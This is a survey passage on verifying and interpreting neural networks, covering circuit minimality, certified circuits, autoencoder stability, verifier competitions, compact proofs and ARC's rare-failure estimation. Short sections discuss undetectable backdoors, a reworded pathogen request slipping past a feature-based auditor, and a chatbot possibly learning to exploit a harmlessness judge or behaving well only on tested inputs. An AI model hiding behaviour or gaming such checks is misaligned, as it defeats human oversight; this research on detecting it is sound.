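The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines all six parts with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so *v*₂ cancels *v*₃, *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, and the output is always *x*₂.

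We can test a proposed circuit by replacing the parts outside it with 0. The circuits {*v*₁} and {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} both give *x*₂, and so does {*v*₂, *v*₄}, because *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ = *x*₂. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 reproduce the network exactly on every input. A researcher who found {*v*₁} would report that the network copies *x*₂, while one who found {*v*₂, *v*₄} would report that it mixes in *x*₁ and then removes it.

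Asking for the smallest circuit helps only if "smallest" has a precise meaning. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality:

| Level | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | {*v*₂, *v*₄} |
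| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | {*v*₁} |

The replacement value matters here too. If the removed parts are set to 1 instead of 0, {*v*₁} gives the wrong answer on every input, because five extra 1s flip the result. {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} also fails, because three extra 1s flip it too. Only {*v*₂, *v*₄} still works, because four extra 1s cancel out.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about damage. Someone who believes {*v*₁} is the mechanism would expect deleting *v*₄ to have no effect, but deleting it changes the full network's output to *x*₁. An explanation that is exact for the current network can therefore be wrong about what will happen after someone prunes or retrains it.

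The same ambiguity arises when researchers start from an algorithm instead of a circuit. They match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, swap the activations of those parts between inputs, and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms can get a perfect score on the same network, and the same algorithm can get a perfect score when matched to different parts of it. Some researchers conclude that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts or controls behaviour. That is reasonable for a guarantee about an unchanged network, provided the match holds for every input in the specification.

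### Why good circuits are hard to find

A network of just 50 neurons has about 10^15 subsets of neurons, too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that no efficient method is likely to exist for many versions of the circuit discovery problem.

Finding a circuit of at most *u* neurons that matches the full network's output on one known input is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. If the circuit must match on every possible input, the problem falls in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input on which it fails. The difficulty remains in shallower networks. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods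 that always come close to the smallest size, and several kinds that may occasionally fail.

Checking whether a behaviour survives every removal of up to *k* neurons is also hard in general, but it becomes manageable when only a few neurons are suspected of being backups.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find for a known input. A computer can list the neurons in any order and remove them from the end. The behaviour is present with all the neurons and absent with none, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. The computer can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. However, the resulting circuit may contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do not contribute to the behaviour.

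Popular automated methods remove one component at a time and keep the change if performance hardly falls. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because these methods run quickly, they probably find quasi-minimal circuits and not the small, fully faithful ones researchers want. This would help explain why circuits that look faithful on the test data often fail elsewhere.

These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, which also form part of every transformer. Trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easier to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Solvers for other NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and researchers could adapt them to the version of the problem with known inputs, but not to the version that covers all inputs, which a guarantee would need.

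### Proving that a circuit matches its network

A circuit can match a network on every input tested and still differ from it on others. For example, a network that computes *x* + ReLU(*x* − 0.9) and a circuit that keeps only *x* give the same outputs at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but differ by 0.1 at *x* = 1.

Hadad and colleagues avoid sampling by joining the network and its circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input *z*, and the parts outside the circuit are set to fixed values in the circuit's half. A verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole region of inputs, then tries to prove that

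‖circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* in the region

The region contains every image made by changing the pixels of a given image by up to a small amount. To build a circuit, the algorithm removes one component at a time and puts it back if the verifier can no longer prove the bound.

The researchers compared this with the same algorithm using ordinary sampled tests, on small image classifiers. The sampled circuits held throughout the region in 46.5% of cases for everyday photographs, 27.6% for traffic signs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for images from a taxiing aircraft. The certified circuits held in 100% of cases, as certification guarantees, and were only slightly larger. For the photographs, they averaged about 19 filters (small pattern detectors), compared with 16 for the sampled circuits. Finding a certified circuit for the photographs took about 50 minutes, compared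 with about a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

A second certificate covers the choice of replacement value. The circuit receives a fixed image, while the removed parts may take any values they could have on any image in the region. The verifier must prove that the output stays within δ for all of these values. Circuits that the researchers had found by replacing the removed parts with zeros or averages passed in only 33% to 63% of cases.

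Combining the certificates can also make the search more reliable. In the toy network, {*v*₁} works but {*v*₁, *v*₂} does not, so a search that removes one part at a time can stop at {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃}. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the allowed replacement values, adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Removing one part at a time then always leads to a subset-minimal circuit.

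The verifiers do not yet handle state-of-the-art models. Each proof also covers only slightly altered versions of particular images, so a proof for one photograph of a frog does not apply to a different photograph of a frog.

### Proving that a circuit is stable

Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of examples, and replacing a few examples can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a standard search method returned markedly different circuits for paraphrases of the same prompts. The paper's method guarantees that a limited number of changes to the examples will not reverse a decision about whether a component belongs in the circuit.

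The method runs an existing circuit search 1,000 times, randomly deleting some of the examples each time. In the image experiments, each example has a 60% chance of being deleted in each run by default. If more than 95% of the runs agree on whether a component belongs in the circuit, the method certifies it as in or out. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

The guarantee follows from counting the runs that a change could affect. If somebody alters one example, the runs that delete it come out exactly as before. These make up 60% of the total, so at most 40% of the votes can change, and a component with more than 95% support keeps more than 55%. After two alterations, only 0.6² = 36% of the runs are sure to be unaffected, and the component could lose its majority. In general, with deletion probability *p* and vote threshold τ, the majority is safe against *r* alterations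 if

τ − (1 − *p*^*r*) ≥ ½

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because it relies on a sample of runs. Protecting against five alterations at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time, so a search would work only if it started with many examples.

This approach works on larger networks than Hadad and colleagues' method does because it never analyses the network itself. Reusing calculations keeps the computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search. On GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the two-names task used 58% fewer connections than ordinary ones and still answered every test prompt correctly.

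The results on images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the full ResNet-101 model was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The high score therefore may not be a sign that the circuits capture the real concept, as they take it to be. The circuits also didn't reproduce the model's behaviour on these images, since a faithful circuit would have scored about 7%.

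In the digital-watch circuit, certification kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. If the model does use wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit is a tidier but less accurate explanation. Anani and colleagues warn against reading a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour.

### Features that change when a sentence is reworded

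In a September 2026 study, Ladner and Althoff examine sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret large language models. They open with the example of a request about growing a pathogen in a culture. The most active features describe pathogens, so a safety auditor who reads them would block the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features describe workplace culture, and the same auditor would allow the request.

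The researchers tested stand-ins for five model families at three levels of rewording. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced every content word before a chosen target word, or had another language model rewrite the sentence around the target. At each layer they compared the 20 most active features before and after the rewording, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. The table leaves out the middle level.

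| Model | Stand-in | One synonym: worst layer (average) | Full rewrite: worst layer (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 (0.37) | 0.05 (0.13) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.38 (0.54) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 (0.78) | 0.33 (0.54) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 (0.57) | 0.20 (0.31) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.30 (0.44) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 (0.67) | 0.20 (0.38) |
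| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 (0.66) | 0.33 (0.42) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 (0.64) | 0.21 (0.35) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 (0.49) | 0.12 (0.20) |

An overlap of 0.27 means that roughly eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means about two. These figures cover only the rewordings that the researchers tried, so another rewording may leave fewer features in place.

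A useless stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap of 1, so Ladner and Althoff also bound the gap between the stand-in and the part of the model it imitates. They enclose the activations from many rewordings in a region at each layer. A verifier then looks for the smallest δ for which it can prove that every number in the stand-in's output stays within δ of the model part's output throughout that region.

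The researchers proved that the gap was below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2. Rewording changed the model's own activations by about the same amount, so the error was as large as the changes an auditor would want to detect. In later layers, the gap grew so large that the researchers doubt the features can still be interpreted. The verifier's conservative bounds do not explain this growth, because the largest errors they found also grew.

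They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6, penalising error over the whole region instead of only on ordinary inputs. The certified gap fell by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. But the verifier could prove that only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features would stay in the top 20 under every rewording it covered.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to the model. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. When a synonym changes the prediction, an accurate stand-in's features should change too. An auditor therefore can't tell from a change in features alone whether the model or the stand-in is unstable.

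Each proof covers only one layer. To cover the whole model, the researchers would have to prove that every possible output of one block lies inside the region certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region is about five times too small. A close match also does not ensure that the stand-in has a feature for everything that matters. If it has no feature for pathogens, an auditor will never see one.

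### From a certified explanation to a guarantee

All three certificates apply to the explanation and don't guarantee that the network behaves well. If a traffic-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, a circuit that made the same mistake could receive Hadad and colleagues' certificate. A circuit that inserts security holes into code can be perfectly stable, and an autoencoder can reproduce a dangerous model's activations as closely as a safe one's.

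A certified match could be one step in a proof about behaviour. Suppose each of the circuit's scores is within δ of the network's throughout a region. If one can also prove that the circuit's score for "stop" exceeds all its other scores by more than 2δ throughout that region, then the network must answer "stop" there. But the verifier already had to analyse the full network together with its circuit to certify the match, so it would probably have been easier to prove the answer for the network directly.

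## Proving a bound on what a network does

A direct proof about a network shows that no input in a set *X* leads to an output in a set *U* of forbidden outputs. For an image classifier, *X* might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount, and *U* every output in which a wrong label scores highest. A verifier proves the statement, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To find a proof, verifiers calculate with ranges of numbers instead of single inputs.

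### Bounding a network with two neurons

Take the network

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

and let *x* be any number from 0 to 2. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron and then combines them. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so the output lies in [−1, 2].

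This bound is correct but loose. An output of −1 would require the first neuron to be at 0, which happens only when *x* = 0, and the second to be at 1, which happens only when *x* = 2. Understanding how the network works gives a tighter bound. When *x* is at most 1, the second neuron is off and the output is *x*. When *x* is above 1, both neurons are on and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The network clips its input at 1, so its output always lies in [0, 1]. If outputs above 1.5 were forbidden, this tighter bound would prove the network safe, but the interval bound would not.

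Extra computation can make up for a lack of understanding. In branch and bound, a verifier splits the input set into pieces, bounds the output on each, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. For a piece of width *w* that lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives [1 − *w*, 1 + *w*]. Pieces of width 0.5 are enough to rule out outputs above 1.5, but ruling out outputs above 1.01 takes 100 pieces. If a network had ten inputs and the verifier cut the range of each into 100 pieces, it would have 10^20 boxes to check.

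Better verifiers enclose each neuron between two straight lines, which keeps track of how the neuron depends on the input. For *x* from 0 to 2, ReLU(*x* − 1) is at least *x* − 1 and at most *x*/2. The output, *x* − ReLU(*x* − 1), is therefore at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 and at least *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2, which is never negative. This gives the bound [0, 1] without any splitting. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the neurons accumulate, so the best tools combine these lines with splitting. They often split on whether a neuron is on or off, because in either case the neuron is exactly a straight line.

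Each such split can double the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Particular networks can still be easy to verify. In the example, the first neuron is on for every *x* above 0, so a verifier never has to split on it.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. Eleven teams entered the next competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of just over two minutes.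 These are some of the networks and properties in the competition:

| Network | Weights | What the verifier has to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable within a given region |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Its plans break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Predictor of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The predicted remaining life stays in the expected range |
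| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 94% of the problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that used the same kind of bounds without branching produced 544 proofs. The 94% depends heavily on which problems the participants proposed, so it does not predict how often the winner would succeed on networks outside the competition.

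The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input numbers. Transformers are hard to verify even when they are small. The proposed vision transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-2 small has more than 1,600 times as many weights as these networks.

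A verifier can also be wrong. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner did so once, and a tool with a last-minute bug did so 955 times. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network rounds at every step. The organisers do not yet require proofs that others can check, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, but they hope to eventually.

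Even the best results for language models cover very little. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) mainly study how stable attention heads are, but they also tried to certify the next token that GPT-2 small predicts. They allowed each number representing the prompt's tokens to change by up to 0.002. For 90% of the 50 prompts they tested, they certified that the predicted token would stay ahead of its 19 closest rivals under any such change. For 40%, they certified that it would stay ahead of every other token in the vocabulary.

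A change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Each region therefore contains only one real prompt, and running the model once would show what it predicts for that prompt. The certificates are also not quite proofs, because carrying the bounds through several layers required the largest error, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples. Samples can miss the worst error, so they doubled the estimate for safety. They then searched for counterexamples in 450 cases, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found none.

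### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most of these proofs concern inputs close to one example. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead set out to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They asked whether understanding the network would shorten the proof.

Each of their proofs has two parts. A program calculates a number *b* from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program can never overstate the accuracy of any network of that design:

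*b* ≤ average accuracy over all inputs

They measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, the program can always return *b* = 0, which takes no work but is vacuous, meaning it gives no information about the network's accuracy. At the other extreme, it can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations.

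The task, called Max-of-K, is to output the largest of *K* whole numbers. The main experiments used four numbers, each from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences. That was few enough for the researchers to run them all and compare each bound with the true value. They trained 151 transformers from different random starts, or seeds. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

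Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm in one network and confirmed it in the others. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 12, 15, 9, the number 15 therefore receives about 97% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the attention head.

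They then used this explanation to write shorter proofs. One of them relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the sequence 60, 10, 20, 5, for example, the maximum is 60 and the last number is 5. If the network answers correctly on every sequence built from those two numbers and just one of the others, it must also answer correctly on the original, because averaging two influences that each leave the answer correct also leaves it correct. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so the researchers call this the cubic proof.

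Even shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. They group the numbers far below the maximum, which receive little attention, and assume the worst case for the whole group. They also bound different parts of the network separately, which loosens the overall bound in the same way as interval arithmetic.

A small example shows how understanding a network reduces this looseness. Suppose one part of a network contributes −10*y* and another contributes 10*y* + *z*, where *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1. The total is *z*, so its minimum is 0. Bounding the parts separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because the first minimum uses *y* = 1 and the second uses *y* = 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on *y* can average it over *z* to get 10*y* + ½, then subtract that average from the second part and add it to the first. The two minima are then ½ and −½, so the bound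 is 0, which matches the true minimum.

This step doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove, at roughly the same cost:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average over 151 networks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic, with the averaging step | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Shorter than cubic, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |
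| Attention and direct path both simplified further | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every sequence, but its guarantee is looser. It allows for nearly 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks make about 13,000 on average.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: the exhaustive one, the cubic one and 100 shorter variants. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but they used more of the explanation. The researchers estimated that the exhaustive proof left about a billion quantities unexplained, the cubic one 16,000 and the shorter ones 4,000 to 8,000. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

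A proof can therefore also test an explanation. It has to allow for the worst values the unexplained parts could take, so unlike an ablation, it doesn't depend on a choice of replacement value.

### Proof as a test of rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the disputed networks that combine permutations. They trained 100 networks on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network must output the result of doing one after the other.

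Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that exactly follows an explanation of the real one. For each input, they calculated how far the right answer's score leads in the idealised network and how much that lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input, but if it could shrink by 6, the proof fails. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs on which the proof succeeds.

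An earlier explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues' explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, with most networks close to either 100% or 0%. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55% of networks in which they found no departure.

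A loose bound is weaker evidence about an explanation than a tight one, because the explanation may be right and the proof inefficient. But the usual experiments were worse at exposing a bad explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network for which that team's explanation could not be true, the results still supported the explanation.

### Small errors that add up

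The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that small errors can combine. In the Max-of-K networks, the preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. The product's main component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that component alone causes little error. Simplifying each table before multiplying would take less computation, and each simplification causes only a small error, but the proof has to cover the case where these errors combine in the most damaging way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

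The same thing happens with simple sums. A hundred random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but the worst case is 100. Proving a bound near 10 would require a reason why the errors in this particular network cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short reason exists, and that only the full calculation can show the cancellation. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

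Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, met this problem in Pizza-type networks that add modulo 59. Earlier explanations described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons produce the result. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of the rectangles approximates the area. The actual error of this approximation is 3% to 5%, but the error bound they could prove without running every input was 48% to 70%. The bound is loose because they had no efficient way to account for how too many rectangles in one place partly make up for too few next to it.

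In deep networks, errors can also grow from one layer to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof for a language model automatically, without a person writing one for each model and task. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with a single list of features. The error bound after layer ℓ is

ε_ℓ = *K*_ℓ ε_{ℓ−1} + η_ℓ

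where *K*_ℓ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and η_ℓ is the new error at that layer. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers would be 0.01 × (2^12 − 1), or about 41. The real error might stay tiny throughout.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, and obtained a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but only a vacuous one for the whole model. Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron, so they trained the crosscoder to make one feature dominate at each neuron. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the features easier to analyse, but it has not yet produced a guarantee for a whole language model.

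### Properties nobody can specify

Even if all these problems of scale were solved, the method of Gross and colleagues could bound any average score only after someone had defined that score exactly. This is trivial for Max-of-K, but "harmful" and "deceptive" answers have no comparable definition. A list of banned words is exact, but it would forbid a history lesson about poison gas and allow a recipe written in euphemisms. Deception is even harder to define, because it depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to make the reader believe, and neither appears in the answer.

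A specification can use a second network to judge the output. In a VNN-COMP problem, one network generates a picture of a road with a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Such a proof shows that the two networks agree, but a person might not see a car at that distance, since both networks could make the same mistake. A proof that a chatbot's answers always satisfy a "harmlessness" judge would have the same weakness, and training might even have taught the chatbot to exploit the judge's errors.

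### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

A guarantee about effects in the world also needs a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI". The team that proposed the drone problem at VNN-COMP wanted to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable, so it trained a small network to imitate how a drone moves in two dimensions. Any proof applies to this very simple world model and does not cover what happens if a real drone meets a gust of wind that the model doesn't represent.

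Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that many of these dangers involve systems too complicated to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. He adds that even a good model would need accurate data about the starting conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues handle imperfect knowledge by building uncertainty into the model. A proof about a drone, for example, can cover every wind speed up to some limit instead of assuming one speed. A wider range is more likely to include what really happens, but it makes the guarantee harder to prove and, if the range is wide enough, false. Engineers can probably find a range for a drone that is both realistic and narrow enough for a proof, but nobody knows how to write down the range of ways that millions of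 people might react to a chatbot. The approach therefore looks much more promising for machines with a limited job than for general assistants.

### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Some networks may be designed to resist proof. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of network can plant behaviour in them that nobody can feasibly detect.

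The theorem limits verifiers as well as tests. An efficient verifier that certified the clean networks of this kind and never certified a tampered one would be a detector, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not show that ordinary training hides behaviour in this way, and it does not rule out proofs about other networks. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, and several VNN-COMP problems use networks trained this way. A buyer who did not trust the developer could also ask for evidence of how the network was trained, instead of relying only on the finished weights.

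### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line, which greatly reduces the human labour of verification. If the checker is reliable, nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. AI can also help build verification tools. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it there. AI could similarly write many more proof strategies than the 102 that Gross and colleagues devised.

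An AI system might find an explanation that people have missed and use it to write a much shorter proof. But if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is correct, some true statements about ReLU networks have no short proof for people or AI to find. Nobody yet knows whether the useful safety properties of language models have short proofs.

A better prover does not supply a missing specification either. Ordinary software often has one already. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) mentions that Gross once worked on verifying the encryption code that protects web traffic. The mathematics of the encryption method defines the right answer for that code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system. An AI system could draft a specification of harmlessness, but a proof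 checker would confirm only that the proof matches the draft, and people would still have to decide whether the draft describes what they want.

Even a precise specification can fail to rule out the harm it was meant to prevent. Writing a card number out in words would not break the promise that a chatbot's answers contain no number from a list of customers' bank cards. If this narrow promise is enough, a short program can guarantee it more easily than an analysis of the model can. The program deletes every listed number from each answer before the user sees it, and a programmer can prove that it works whatever the network does.

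## Estimating failures too rare to find by testing

An estimate may still be possible where worst-case proofs are too loose to use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that published AlgZoo, is looking for an algorithm that uses a network's structure to estimate how often it will fail, even if the failures are too rare to have shown up in any test.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a detector classifies a model's answer as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent. The rate of catastrophes is then (10^−6)³ = 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs, but measuring the rate of catastrophes directly would take about 10^18. ARC wants to train the model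 to reduce this kind of estimate.

### Heuristic explanations

A heuristic explanation is an argument for why a quantity has the value it does. It may treat events as independent or random unless there is a known reason not to and, unlike a proof, it can be wrong. For example, suppose we flip three coins, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and want to estimate the probability that "*x*₁ and *x*₂ are both heads" and "*x*₂ and *x*₃ are both heads" are both true. Each statement has probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. But both statements involve *x*₂, so they are both true whenever all three flips are heads, which has probability 1/8. Adding the shared flip to the explanation corrects the estimate.

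The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to score these explanations. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour

and a lower total is better. The first term penalises an explanation that merely lists the network's outputs, because the list is as surprising as the outputs themselves.

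Suppose a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Its last gate combines two signals. Assume that in a random circuit this gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, each signal has an even chance of passing through a NOT, and each signal can come from any of eight places.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
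| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The last gate is an OR of a signal and its opposite | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip. An OR of two random signals is true three times out of four, which leaves log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits for each of the 256 inputs. The last explanation takes 1 bit for the OR, 1 bit for having exactly one NOT, and 3 bits for both signals coming from the same one of eight places. It is a proof, because either a signal or its opposite is always true. The explanation in the middle row gives only part of the reason "true" is common. The totals depend on somewhat arbitrary assumptions about random circuits.

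### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete standard, which compares an estimator with random sampling. Let *M*_θ be a network with weights θ, combined with a detector so that it outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. It takes a context *c* and a random input *x*. The goal is to estimate its average output over *x*, which is the failure rate in that context.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network design has an estimator *G*, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, that meet these conditions:

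- **Advice:** *G* receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and the explanation π. The size of π is at most a constant multiple of the size of θ.
- **Budget:** *G* takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- **Error:** averaged over random contexts, the squared error of *G* is no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples:

E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))]

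- **Method:** *G* is mechanistic, which means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The same explanation has to work for every tolerance and for random contexts. Without the contexts, π could simply contain the answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes mechanistic estimation as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 cases it had checked and give 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Not extrapolating is a sensible precaution with a model that may behave well only on the inputs people test, though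 it seems obtuse in this example.

An estimator that is only as accurate as random sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If a network fails once in a million uses, the typical error from 10,000 random samples is about 1 in 100,000, ten times the failure rate. Always answering "zero" would be more accurate than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

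ARC expects the explanation π to be in a formal language and possibly as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, unlike a feature label or a circuit diagram. Only the estimator has to be able to use π, and ARC does not require the estimator to verify that π is correct.

In the practical version of the principle, a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation as training proceeds, in about the same amount of time. This could roughly double the computation needed for training. ARC thinks the algorithm may need to monitor training because someone could disguise the finished weights. But the accuracy requirement is an average over the random choices made in training, so it could be met even if the estimate for one particular network were badly wrong.

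### Rare outputs of small transformers

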